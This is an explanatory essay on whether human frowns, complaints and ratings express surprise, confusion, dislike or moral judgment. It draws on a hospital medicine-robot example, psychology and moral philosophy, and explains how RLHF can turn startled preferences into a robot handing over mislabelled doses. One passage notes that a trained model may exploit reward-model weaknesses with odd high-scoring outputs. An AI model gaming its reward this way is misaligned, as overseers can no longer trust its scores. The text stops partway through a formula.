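# Does a human signal express surprise, disapproval or a judgment of value?

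## What can a negative reaction to behavior mean?

People respond to what others do, and increasingly to what machines do, with frowns, low marks, complaints and corrections. Such a reaction may mean that the person did not expect the behavior, did not understand it, disliked how it was done, or thought it was wrong. Psychologists mostly study these responses separately. The difference matters in practice to engineers because many AI systems learn how to behave from human reactions, and a system that treats surprise as condemnation will learn to avoid behavior that nobody objects to.

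Suppose a robot delivering medicine in a hospital ward reaches a bed, and the name on the medicine's label does not match the name on the patient's wristband. The robot stops and keeps hold of the medicine, and the nurse beside the bed frowns.

Her frown may only express surprise. The robot has handed over every dose for a month, and she expected it to hand over this one. In that case she isn't objecting to the stop, and the robot should keep stopping for mismatched labels. Or she may not know why it stopped and be wondering about a flat battery or a jammed gripper, in which case the robot should tell her what it found. She may also understand the reason and agree with it, but dislike the shrill alarm and the metal arm frozen a few inches from the patient's face. The robot should then keep the check but change the alarm and where it holds its arm. Finally, she may think that stopping was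 wrong, because the patient married last month, the pharmacy still has the old surname, the hospital numbers match, and the patient is in pain and overdue for the dose. Only in this last case does her frown bear on whether the robot should stop. If she is right, the robot should learn to compare the numbers before it acts on the names.

Her face alone can't show what her reaction means. The muscles that draw the eyebrows down and together contract in anger, but *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, a 2025 review, also lists irritation, confusion, concentration, skepticism, pain, physical effort and triumph. The same feeling can also produce different expressions. *The Confrustion Constellation* (Baker, Cloude and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which some frustrated students looked disgusted and others looked surprised. She may also be frowning because she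 is annoyed with the pharmacy rather than the robot.

### Surprise, confusion, dislike, disapproval, wrongness

An expectation violation is an event that differs from what the observer predicted, whether it turns out better, worse or neither. Surprise is the reaction to it. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, reviewed the mathematical models and found wide agreement that surprise requires comparing a prediction with what happened. If the observer gave the event a probability *p*, a common measure of surprise is −log *p*, which is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A nurse who thought the robot had an even chance of stopping gets 1 bit of surprise when it stops, and a nurse who put the chance at one in 64 gets 6 bits.

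That number measures improbability, which does not always match how surprised people feel. Lottery players would be far more astonished by a draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 than by 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, although the two are equally likely. Barto and colleagues take this example from Palm, an information theorist, and add the example of a television showing static. Each frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so it is highly surprising by the formula, yet viewers soon get bored. Itti and Baldi's rival measure handles static better because it is based on how much an event changes the observer's beliefs about how the world works. By that measure, the nurse's surprise is large if one stop persuades her that the robot reads labels, and small if she already thought it stalled at random.

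Novelty differs from surprise in that the observer detects it by checking memory rather than a prediction. A thing is novel when the observer has not met it before. Barto and colleagues mention someone who clicks the unlock button on a car key and then finds the door locked, which is surprising even though a locked car door is familiar. They also suggest that novelty may always bring surprise, because nobody could have predicted a thing they had never encountered. The ward suggests an exception, since a nurse who has never seen the robot stop could still expect it to after reading yesterday's memo about the new label checks. A memo could therefore prevent some of the frowns without any change to the robot.

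Confusion also starts from a mismatch between what a person knows and what they encounter, but a confused person struggles to make sense of it. *Puzzle-Solving Activity as an Indicator of Epistemic Confusion* defines confusion as a "noticeable lack of understanding and being unsure how to proceed". According to *Measuring aesthetic emotions*, surprise is brief and does not depend on whether people think they can resolve the mismatch. In that paper's questionnaire, the items on confusion grouped with the negative feelings.

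Li and Ross (2023), in *Invoking and identifying task-oriented interlocutor confusion in human-robot interaction*, tried to confuse people working with a humanoid robot and collected data from 81 of them. They took four usual causes of confusion from earlier research: information that is too complex, information that contradicts itself, too little information, and feedback that does not fit the person's last action. The robot at the bedside provides too little information, because it gives no reason for halting, and its feedback does not fit, because it halts after the nurse has done everything correctly. Li and Ross also distinguish productive confusion, in which people are still working on the problem, from unproductive confusion, in which they are stuck and may give up. They add that confusion can accompany anger, despondency or no particular emotion, which is another reason to distrust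 facial expressions.

Dislike is a reaction to an object, while disapproval is a reaction to an action. *An Emotional Agent for Moral Impairment Rehabilitation in TBI Patients* explains that in the OCC theory of emotion, named after the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, people judge events against their goals, actions against their standards, and objects by their own attitudes toward them. The nurse may be displeased by an event (her round will now run late), disapprove of an action (withholding a dose), or dislike an object (the robot's voice). Aesthetic dislike is a negative response to how something looks, sounds or moves, and does not imply that anyone broke a rule. The boundary is not always sharp. The abruptness of the robot's stop is part of its action, and a nurse could find it ugly, or could apply a standard and find it rude.

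Disapproval is a negative attitude toward what an agent did. It may be considered, or it may be a flash of irritation that the person would take back a minute later. Judging the action wrong requires more, because the person must believe that it violated a standard the agent ought to have met, and believe this for reasons that apply to similar cases. If the agent was wrong to stop because the hospital numbers matched and the patient was in pain, it would also be wrong to stop at another bed where both were true, and so would a human porter.

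Researchers disagree about how much else a judgment of wrongness involves. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* sorts moral judgments into four classes of rising complexity, which are evaluations of good and bad, judgments of what the norms permit or require, judgments of wrongness, and blame. In this scheme, a judgment of wrongness combines an evaluation with a norm and applies to intentional actions. *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* uses a simpler definition, in which judging that someone did wrong means judging that they did what a norm forbids, and their intentions often don't matter. The simpler definition suits machines better, since the nurse can think the stop was wrong without first deciding whether a robot intends anything. It remains unclear whether her standard is moral or only clinical.

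### The size and the sign of a prediction error

A prediction error is the gap between what someone expected and what happened. den Ouden, Kok and de Lange (2012), in *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation*, distinguish two forms. The signed error is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The unsigned error is how far the outcome was from what was expected, regardless of direction. They note that only the unsigned form makes sense in plain perception, because an image can be more or less surprising but not better or worse than expected.

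Suppose the nurse expects the robot to save her 5 minutes on each round. On Monday it saves 8, a signed error of +3. A colleague on another ward also expects 5, but there it saves 2, a signed error of −3. The unsigned error is 3 in both cases, so someone who recorded only how startled the nurses were could not tell which round went better than expected and which went worse.

The sign of the error shows only whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. A nurse who expected to save 1 minute and saved 2 has an error of +1, even though the round was still poor. The error also shrinks with experience. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of animal learning that Barto and colleagues describe, each outcome shifts the expectation by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is one half, a nurse who first expects to save 5 minutes and saves 8 every day has errors of +3, +1.5,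 +0.75 and so on toward zero, while the time the robot saves her stays the same. Similarly, a nurse would soon stop being surprised by a robot that brought the wrong dose every morning, though the dose would still be wrong.

The two quantities also play different parts in learning. *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* reports that the sign of the error determines whether a person becomes more or less likely to repeat a choice, while its size affects how much attention they give to the outcome. A machine that reads a large unsigned error as a negative signed one therefore mistakes a signal to pay attention for a signal to avoid the choice.

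### Unexpected is not the same as wrong

An event can be likely or unlikely and, separately, right or wrong, which gives four combinations. "Expected" here means predicted. The word can also describe what people think others ought to do, as when a matron expects her staff to be punctual, but the table's columns cover that normative sense.

| | Right or good | Wrong or bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The robot hands over medicine whose label matches the patient. | The robot leaves medicine unattended on the bedside table, as it does every day. |
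| **Unexpected** | The robot stops, for the first time, over a label that does not match. AlphaGo plays move 37. | The robot, reliable until now, gives a dose to the patient in the next bed. |

A nurse's frown at the dose in the next bed could express surprise or disapproval, so it reveals little about what caused it. Reactions to actions that are unusual but justified, or common but wrong, are more informative. A nurse who frowns at the justified stop but walks past the unattended medicine is probably responding to what is usual on the ward.

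The best-known case of an unexpected and good action comes from a five-game match of the board game Go in March 2016, between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where hardly any professional would have put one. The Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity* quotes the two commentators on the live English broadcast. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange and could not tell whether it was good or bad. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, laughed and said, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee left the room, took almost 16 minutes to reply, and went on to lose the game.

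Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had really surprised him and that he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too. One of the programmers had found in the program's files that the move's probability was about one in ten thousand, or about 13 bits. Redmond called the game "exquisite". Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

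The English broadcast was more mixed than that summary suggests. The same move surprised two people on it, but only one went on to call it an error, while the stronger player withheld judgment, so surprise did not determine the verdict. Strange moves from AlphaGo were also not reliably good. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, reports that the program made a plain mistake at move 79 of the fourth game, and says that an early move in the fifth looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective.

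Garlock's remark did not harm AlphaGo, because the program did not learn from commentators. It learned from the games of human experts and then, as Hassabis recounts, from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, in which training reinforced whatever won. The rules of Go determine the winner, but no such rules exist for scoring a delivery on a hospital ward or a conversation, so designers often use human reactions instead.

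### How ratings become a target

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained robotic and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of examples. Developers now apply RLHF to language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure.

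Developers begin with a model that has already learned to imitate good examples. They have it produce two or more answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer, since most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. From these choices they train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score *r* to any answer. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

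P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then use the reward model in place of people to score the first model's answers. They train the first model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from its original version.

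Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a question about who is president of South Africa. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, possibly because it was correct, fuller or more cautious, but the comparison doesn't record the reason.

Suppose the designers of the care robot use the same method. They film two deliveries with a mismatched label, one in which the robot stops and one in which it hands over the medicine, and ask nurses which they prefer. Seven in ten choose the handover because the stop startled them or because they couldn't see its purpose. The scores that best fit these choices put the handover ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. That difference correctly predicts that 70% of nurses will choose the handover.

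The designers then train the robot on those scores. Under the standard objective, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for straying from its starting behavior. If the robot began by doing each action half the time, then with τ at 1 it will hand over the mismatched medicine 70 percent of the time. With a weaker penalty, τ at 0.25, it will do so 97 percent of the time. A moderate preference that had nothing to do with safety has become a nearly fixed habit of giving out medicine with the wrong name on it. The startled nurses needed a warning and the puzzled ones needed an explanation, but training on the score could only make the robot stop less often.

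The penalty offers little protection here. Liu and colleagues explain that it helps keep the trained model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, for instance by finding odd outputs that score well but that people don't like. The robot, however, is doing what most of the nurses chose, so a stronger penalty would only keep it closer to its earlier even split between stopping and handing over. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so they learn from the same records. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. Human feedback is noisy, as Liu and colleagues stress, and random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of choices. But an unfamiliar stop would startle most nurses and shift their choices in the same direction, so another thousand comparisons would only make the 0.85 estimate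 more precise.

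## When does disliking something become judging it wrong?

The nurses who preferred the handover showed only which delivery they liked better. Some may also have thought it was wrong for the robot to stop, but philosophers have long disagreed about what such a judgment is. Some hold that judging an act wrong means having, or expressing, a special kind of feeling about it. Others hold that it is a belief, which can be true or false like a belief about the dose. The two accounts therefore differ on whether to look for a feeling or a belief when deciding if a frown expresses a moral judgment.

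### Hume: feeling from a general point of view

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". He thought that seeing a generous act pleases people, seeing a treacherous one pains them, and the feeling itself is the approval or disapproval. Because many things please or pain people without being good or evil, Hume distinguished between kinds of pleasure. Wine and music both please, for example, but people call only the music harmonious. The moral kind of feeling arises only when a person considers someone's character "without reference to our particular interest". An enemy's good qualities can therefore hurt us and still command our respect, although Hume conceded that most people struggle even to admit that an enemy has a pleasant voice.

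He also denied that rarity makes an act vicious, since heroic virtue is as unusual as brutality. By that reasoning, the robot's stop is not worse because it was the first in a month.

People feel more strongly about what is close to them, so Hume had to explain how they ever reach a general view. *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, gives the example of a man who feels more affection for his faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman patriot, but does not think the servant more admirable. He knows that he would feel more for Brutus if he stood as near to him. People correct what they see in the same way. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Hume admitted that the correction sometimes changes only people's language, without changing their feelings.

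So if the nurse is cross because her round will run late, her frown shows that uncorrected feeling, even if she sets it aside in what she says a minute later. She could check herself by imagining the same stop on a ward where she has never worked. In *Conclusion*, the last section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume finds the same difference in vocabulary. A man who calls another his enemy speaks for himself, while a man who calls him vicious expects his whole audience to agree. Likewise, the nurse speaks for herself if she says "it's making me late", but she expects others to agree if she says "it left a patient in pain over a surname".

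Hume's account is hard to apply to a robot. He thought an action was virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality of character, so the nurse could learn little from a single stop. She could learn more from a settled tendency to put paperwork before pain, though that tendency might reveal the designers' character rather than the robot's.

### Stevenson: inviting others to share an attitude

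The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), objected to theories that turn moral claims into reports about who approves of what. Someone who tells a man that he oughtn't to steal is trying to make him disapprove of stealing, not informing him that people disapprove of it. Stevenson compared this to the difference between irrigating a desert and describing it. He roughly translated "This is good" as "I do like this; do so as well", but immediately added that nobody can like a thing just by trying and that "good" works more subtly than a command. The moral use of the word concerns something stronger than liking. People are disappointed when something they merely like fares badly, but indignant or shocked when it is something they morally approve of.

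On this account, a grimace the nurse makes alone lacks part of a moral statement, because she isn't asking anyone to agree with her. If she tells a colleague that the robot should not have stopped, she is asking him to share her attitude. She will feel she has failed if he only answers that he can see she disapproves.

Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest. In the first, one person thinks something is true and the other thinks it is false. In the second, they want different things, and neither is content to let the other's wishes stay as they are. For example, one friend proposes the cinema and the other a concert. The first mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the second that Toscanini is conducting. Such facts can settle the disagreement, because what people want often depends on what they believe. But a sympathetic person and a cold one might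 agree on every consequence of paying a public dole and still disagree about whether to pay it.

Suppose the nurse thinks matching hospital numbers rule out a mix-up, and a pharmacist knows of two wristbands misprinted last week. They can settle that dispute by checking the records. Now suppose they agree that one such dose in ten thousand would go to the wrong patient, and that each check leaves a patient in pain for twenty minutes. If they still disagree about stopping, more data on errors will not help, and the average of their ratings will represent neither view.

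Stevenson accepted that when people have no more facts to appeal to, they can settle a moral dispute only by persuasion, not by any rational method. Many readers find this hard to accept because it leaves no way to say that one side has better reasons and is not just more persuasive.

### Strawson: resentment and ill will

The philosopher Peter Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, began with how people react when they deal with one another. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. We resent the attitude that an action shows.

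Strawson divided excuses into two kinds. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" make it inappropriate to resent the man for this particular injury, but others could still resent him on another occasion. "He's only a child" is a reason to view the person differently altogether. Strawson called this view the objective attitude, in which people see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. He wrote that they can fight someone they see this way but cannot quarrel with him.

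In his account, moral indignation is the same reaction felt on behalf of others. He added that people can also be indignant on their own behalf, provided they could feel the same attitude on someone else's. A personal stake therefore doesn't rule out moral judgment, though a careless reading of Hume might suggest it does. The patient has more at stake than anyone in whether the robot hands over the dose, and he can still judge that the robot was wrong to stop.

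Strawson was writing about human beings. A robot presumably bears the nurse no ill will, so resenting it would be a mistake, much like resenting a jammed door. She could still resent the company that sold a robot unable to check hospital numbers. The excuses Strawson describes also show that someone can judge an act wrong without blaming whoever did it. If the nurse learns that nobody had given the robot access to the numbers, her anger at it may vanish while she still thinks it should have handed over the medicine. A system that tracked only her anger would wrongly record that she had changed her mind about the stop.

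### Gibbard: which feelings make sense

People also judge acts wrong without feeling anything. The philosopher Allan Gibbard addressed this in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) by asking which feelings make sense, whether or not anyone has them. Roughly, an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. For Gibbard, someone who says a feeling makes sense is expressing their acceptance of norms that allow it. Sinnott-Armstrong identifies this "norm-expressivist" analysis as the book's central claim in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*.

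An exhausted nurse may therefore feel nothing when she sees medicine left unattended and still judge it wrong, because she accepts norms under which resentment would make sense. She may also feel furious while thinking that her fury makes no sense. Justin D'Arms, a philosopher of emotion, gave Scarantino a similar example in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (2016). A teenager who has become convinced that there is nothing wrong with being gay still feels ashamed because his family and society condemn it, so his shame doesn't reveal his own judgment.

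Guilt makes no obvious sense for a care robot, so on a strict reading of Gibbard the robot cannot do wrong. The nurse might mean that a porter who withheld the dose would have reason to feel guilty, or that the robot's designers have reason to.

### Judgments as beliefs

The main rival view is that a judgment of wrongness states a belief that can be true or false. The nurse could then be mistaken about the stop in the same way she could be mistaken about the patient's number. This explains why people call their own past moral views errors, and why they think slavery was wrong even where most people accepted it. Stevenson replied that he could not find what such a truth would be about. He also thought that anyone who recognizes something as good must become more inclined to favor it, which is easier to explain if the judgment includes an attitude.

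Emotion-based theories have the reverse difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), one attraction of these theories is that they make sense of morality's practical side, and one challenge is explaining its apparent objectivity. The two approaches can also be combined, since a belief that an act merits resentment could be true or false.

For anyone collecting ratings, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because neither side lets a majority decide what is wrong. If judgments of wrongness are beliefs that can be true or false, the 70 percent of nurses who chose the handover might all be mistaken. Stevenson rejected that view, but he also complained that defining "good" as what most people would approve of ends in "counting noses", and pointed out that a man who loses the vote need not change his mind. The nurses' preferences would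 settle whether the robot should stop only under the crude majority definition he was attacking.

### The moralistic fallacy

In 2000, D'Arms and his colleague Daniel Jacobson described a related confusion, the moralistic fallacy, which is to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it "would be wrong or vicious to feel" (quoted in Yao, 2023, *The good fit*). An emotion is fitting, in their sense, when it presents its object accurately, as fear does when the object is dangerous. Whether it is morally right to feel the emotion is a separate question. D'Arms gave Scarantino two examples. A good friend shouldn't be amused by a cruel joke about you, but the joke may still be funny. Someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound should try not to feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, even though the wound is disgusting.

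On the ward, a manager might ask the nurses to be patient with the robot because its engineers are nervous and working hard. That may be a good reason not to be annoyed, but it does not show that the stop was acceptable. A nurse may likewise feel that loyalty to her patient requires her to be angry, but that duty would not show that anyone had wronged him.

Berys Gaut points out that it can be wrong to laugh at the antics of a man with a fragile ego even when it is all right to be amused by them. A rater who has learned to be polite may likewise hide a reaction that was fitting and morally innocent.

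Yao accepts that these inferences can be mistakes but thinks that D'Arms and Jacobson find the fallacy in too many places. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous person sees situations accurately, so a moral fault in an emotion can also be a fault of perception. For example, if a vain nurse takes every delay as an insult to her rank, her vanity is a moral failing and also a good reason to doubt that anyone has insulted her. D'Arms and Jacobson had answered this kind of view with the example of a brave warrior who feels no fear before a battle he must win, although the battle is fearsome. The example shows that a virtuous person's feelings are not a perfect guide to what fits, but not that character is irrelevant. The nurse's vanity is evidence that her anger is unfitting, although what makes it unfitting is that nobody slighted her.

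### Four working marks

None of these theories is generally accepted, but together they suggest four signs that someone is judging an act wrong. The person can give reasons, applies them to similar cases, would hold the same view if different people were affected, and keeps that view after thinking it over.

Stevenson thought that people support moral claims with facts about what an act is like and what it leads to. If the nurse's only answer is that the stop was horrible to watch, she has not yet given a reason to think it wrong. But people can invent reasons after the fact. D'Arms told Scarantino that he rejects the view that moral judgments are mostly rationalizations of emotional alarms, though he sees a grain of truth in it. The second mark offers a partial check, because an invented reason often fails when a similar case comes up. If the nurse says that the robot must never keep a patient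 in pain waiting, one can ask whether that includes a patient whose hospital number does not match.

The third mark comes from Hume and Strawson. D'Arms used much the same idea when Scarantino asked him about experiments by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys refused a piece of cucumber after seeing a neighbor get a grape for the same work. He said that anger at receiving less is compatible with having no interest in equality. A concern for justice would extend to what other animals receive. The test has to allow for duties that depend on relationships. A mother who neglects her own child fails in a duty that a stranger doesn't have, so her case has to be compared with that of another mother and her child.

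D'Arms cites the philosopher David Velleman's idea that reacting becomes valuing when people reflect on their reactions and regulate them by what they think it makes sense to feel. A flash of irritation fails this test, but a prejudice can pass it, because tests like this help to show whether someone is making a judgment, not whether the judgment is right.

A music critic also gives reasons, applies them to other performances and sticks to them after a second hearing, so these habits do not fully separate moral judgments from aesthetic ones. Hume compared the way people correct their moral judgments to the way they allow for distance when they see a beautiful face from far away. But the reasons are about different things. A nurse who thinks the stop wrong thinks that someone owed the patient better treatment, while the critic may think a performance dreadful without thinking that the pianist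 owed anyone a better one.

A wince at a badly written but honest apology can express dislike or moral judgment, depending on the reasons for it. Suppose a junior doctor forgot to order a patient's scan and sends him a stiff, repetitive, misspelled note that says exactly what she did and how she will put it right. If the patient winces only at the prose, he is expressing aesthetic dislike. He would wince at an equally clumsy menu, and a graceful note that blamed the computer would please him more, even though it would be a worse apology. But he may wince because he thinks she couldn't be bothered to read the note through. That would be a moral complaint about her attitude, and Strawson observed that the injury in rudeness can lie almost entirely in the attitude shown. The complaint should disappear if the patient learns that she was writing in her third language.

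Harmless but disgusting acts are harder to classify. A porter, alone in the staff kitchen, eats soup from a new, sterile bedpan and then throws the bedpan away. A colleague who hears about it says it is just wrong. She may first mention germs, then remember that the bedpan was sterile. If she would have no objection to an identical vessel sold as a soup bowl, her reason does not carry over to similar cases, and on reflection she may settle for calling the act revolting. Her disgust might be fitting, like disgust at the soldier's wound, without anyone having done wrong. Another colleague might believe that people should not degrade themselves even in private, apply this to herself, and keep to it for years. Her view has all four marks, so it is a judgment of wrongness, though it may be mistaken.

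People may stop reacting to a familiar injustice while still judging it wrong. Suppose a hospital ward always washes patients without visitors last because nobody complains on their behalf. A nurse who has seen this every morning for ten years no longer frowns at it. When asked, she immediately says that it is unfair, that it would be unfair on any ward, and that she would think so even if her own mother benefited. This fits Gibbard's account, since she accepts norms under which resentment would make sense, even though she no longer feels any. A machine that learned from her facial expressions would not learn that she thinks the washing order is unfair.

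### Moral and conventional rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel separated wrongness from mere irregularity in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983) by distinguishing moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, from conventional rules, which coordinate life within a group. He and his colleagues asked children about breaches of each kind, such as hitting another child and calling a teacher by her first name. They asked whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another school or country. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that using first names would be fine if the rules permitted it.

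The same questions apply on the ward. If the hospital dropped its rule that the robot must chime before entering a room, a silent entry would no longer be a fault, but giving one patient another's medicine would still be wrong even without a rule against it. The disputed stop involves both kinds of rule, because the choice of names or numbers as the official identifier is a convention, while having an identifier at all is meant to prevent harm.

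Critics have challenged the distinction between moral rules and conventions. Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) found that Hindu participants in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food, dress and mourning as binding on everyone and impossible to change, although Americans would have called them conventions. Turiel and his colleagues replied that many of these people believed the acts did real harm, for instance to a dead father's soul, so they were applying a familiar moral principle to different beliefs about the world. That reply works less well for people who condemn an act while agreeing that it hurts nobody, as some participants in later experiments on disgust did.

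The other attack on Turiel's account uses harmful acts. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked people about an officer who whips a drunken sailor, and far more of them accepted the whipping when the story was set three hundred years ago than when it was set in the present. Their judgments of a plainly harmful act depended on time and custom, which on Turiel's account should happen only with conventions. His defenders can say that people imagine the old ship differently, perhaps as a place where discipline kept the crew alive. Even so, harm, independence from authority and application everywhere do not always go together, so a nurse who says that the robot's stop would be fine under a different hospital policy may still think the robot was wrong to stop today.

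## Is surprise itself unpleasant?

When a robot stops because a label doesn't match, a nurse may frown before she has any opinion about it. Psychologists disagree about whether surprise feels bad in itself. If it does, people's first reactions will be biased against every unexpected act by a machine that learns from them, even an act they approve of a moment later.

One position is that surprise is neutral. Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl (2017), in *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise*, argue that a large enough mismatch between belief and perception interrupts what people are doing, turns their attention to the event and produces the feeling of surprise. In their account, people work out whether the event is good or bad for them only afterwards.

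The other position is that the interruption is itself slightly unpleasant. Topolinski and Strack (2015), in *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, start from earlier findings that people tend to dislike what is hard to process. Their example is running into a neighbor in a foreign airport. The traveler had not predicted who would be there, but the neighbor does not fit the scene and takes a moment to recognize. On their account, this difficulty causes a brief bad feeling, which switches people from routine to careful thinking. The feeling is weak and may be unconscious, and the traveler can still be delighted to see the neighbor a few seconds later.

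Writers have disagreed about whether surprise is unpleasant since at least the nineteenth century. Noordewier (2016), in *The dynamics of surprise and curiosity*, quotes the philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that some surprises delight people, some make them suffer and many do neither. Darwin thought that extreme astonishment was close to terror, and noted that many people saw horror or pain in photographs of a surprised face. More recently, the psychologist Andrew Ortony argued that surprise does not qualify as an emotion, and *Surprise as an Emotion* replied that a large body of research shows it does have a valence.

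### The first few seconds

Noordewier and Breugelmans tested the negative view in experiments published in 2013. They asked 326 people to describe an "unexpected" event from their own lives and another 120 to describe a "surprising" one. Everyone rated how they had felt when the event happened and how they had felt shortly afterward, once they understood it. On a 5-point scale, where higher numbers meant better feelings, the average rose from 2.75 to 3.11 for unexpected events and from 3.96 to 4.10 for surprising ones. People remembered feeling worse at first, but those who recalled a "surprising" event remembered feeling good even then.

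The word "surprise" may explain part of that difference, because people associate it with parties and presents. When 81 students rated photographs of faces from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), surprised faces averaged 3.72 without a label and 4.25 with the word "surprise" underneath. Labels made no reliable difference to the ratings of happy, sad or frightened faces. A questionnaire that asks people how "surprised" they were may therefore lead them to think of pleasant events.

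Memory can also blend the first moment with what followed, so Noordewier and Breugelmans used television footage. They took stills of 11 people on two Dutch programs who had just discovered a renovated garden or learned that an antique was valuable. The stills began at the moment of surprise and continued at one-second intervals for four seconds. On the same 7-point scale, 119 viewers rated the first expressions as mildly negative, with an average of 3.39, even though the people had just had good news. The last expressions averaged 4.37, but the rise was uneven, with 4.00 after one second and 3.61 after two. These ratings show how the faces looked to others, not how the people felt, and there were only 11 faces.

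Topolinski and Strack recorded muscle activity with electrodes on the faces of 28 people, over the muscle that draws the brows together in a frown, the one that raises the corners of the mouth and the one that lifts the eyebrows. They told the participants that the electrodes measured skin conductance, to hide their interest in facial movement. The participants read 44 trivia statements for six seconds each. Half were unsurprising, such as the fact that women live longer than men, and half were surprising, such as the claim that a man called Johnny Walker invented matches. The frowning muscle was more active during the surprising statements, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.48). The other two muscles showed no reliable difference.

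Since the statements were neutral, bad news can't explain the frowning, but mental effort might. Topolinski and Strack reply that effort usually also moves the eyebrow-lifting muscle, which did not respond. But a study of 28 people can easily miss a real difference, and the test of whether surprise affected the three muscles differently fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Topolinski and Strack acknowledge that some statements may have caused confusion or annoyance. They averaged the muscle activity over the full six seconds, so the experiment can't show that the frown came first.

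Noordewier and van Dijk (2018), in *Surprise*, followed the timing more closely and found no consistent early frown. In their first experiment, 52 people looked at pictures of buildings until a moving image of a puppy suddenly appeared. Face-reading software detected more positive expressions only six to eight seconds later. Trained coders counted 22 people who smiled, 9 who lowered their brows and 23 who made none of the movements they were looking for. The brow movements began, on average, almost five seconds after the puppy appeared.

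In the second experiment, people looked at a series of neutral faces before seeing either a woman in a pig-nose mask or a man with wounds on his face. The two pictures were about equally surprising. The software detected no difference between the two groups' expressions for the first two seconds, but a clear difference after four seconds. Of the 52 people who saw the wounded man, 14 lowered their brows, compared with 1 of the 60 who saw the mask. If surprise alone caused frowning, both groups should have frowned. Noordewier and van Dijk concluded that their results gave no evidence that surprise is negative, only that positive expressions take time to appear. They add that pictures on a computer may be too mild to make most people's faces move.

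A system that learns from faces therefore needs data on when each expression occurred. Noordewier and van Dijk describe an earlier experiment in which people unexpectedly saw a photograph of themselves. Their frowning muscles tightened slightly, and one to three seconds later their smiling muscles became active. A system that scored only the first moment would have recorded displeasure. On the ward, an immediate reading would record the nurse's expression before she had looked at the label. A later reading would show more of what she thinks of the stop, though by then she may also be reacting to a call from the next bed. The system also should not count a blank face as approval, since nearly half the people in both experiments showed none of the coded movements.

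Reisenzein and colleagues think the evidence that surprise starts out unpleasant is weak. They accept that people may be upset to find themselves wrong when they care about being right, but see no proof that a failed prediction hurts when nothing depends on it. The psychologists Miceli and Castelfranchi have suggested that the mind has a built-in goal of predicting correctly, so each failure automatically feels bad, as a bad taste does. Reisenzein and colleagues answer that such an aversion would discourage exploration, whereas people willingly visit unfamiliar towns and enjoy surprising turns in novels. They also argue that even if every surprise brought a bad feeling, the feeling would be an effect of surprise, not part of it. That distinction matters for a theory of emotion, but not for interpreting the nurse's frown, which would look the same either way.

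### Surprise as a deduction from value

A brief bad feeling would have more practical importance if it changed what people chose afterward. There is some evidence of this in animals. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study in which rhesus monkeys hesitated over better-than-expected offers of food and repeatedly looked away before taking it. They built the idea into the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with *Q* as the value a person expects from an option and *r* as what the option delivers. In their version, the person learns from a reduced value, *S*:

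S = r − d|r − Q|

Here |r − Q| is the unsigned prediction error, and *d* sets how much value each unit of surprise removes. The expectation then moves a fraction α of the way toward *S*:

new Q = Q + α(S − Q)

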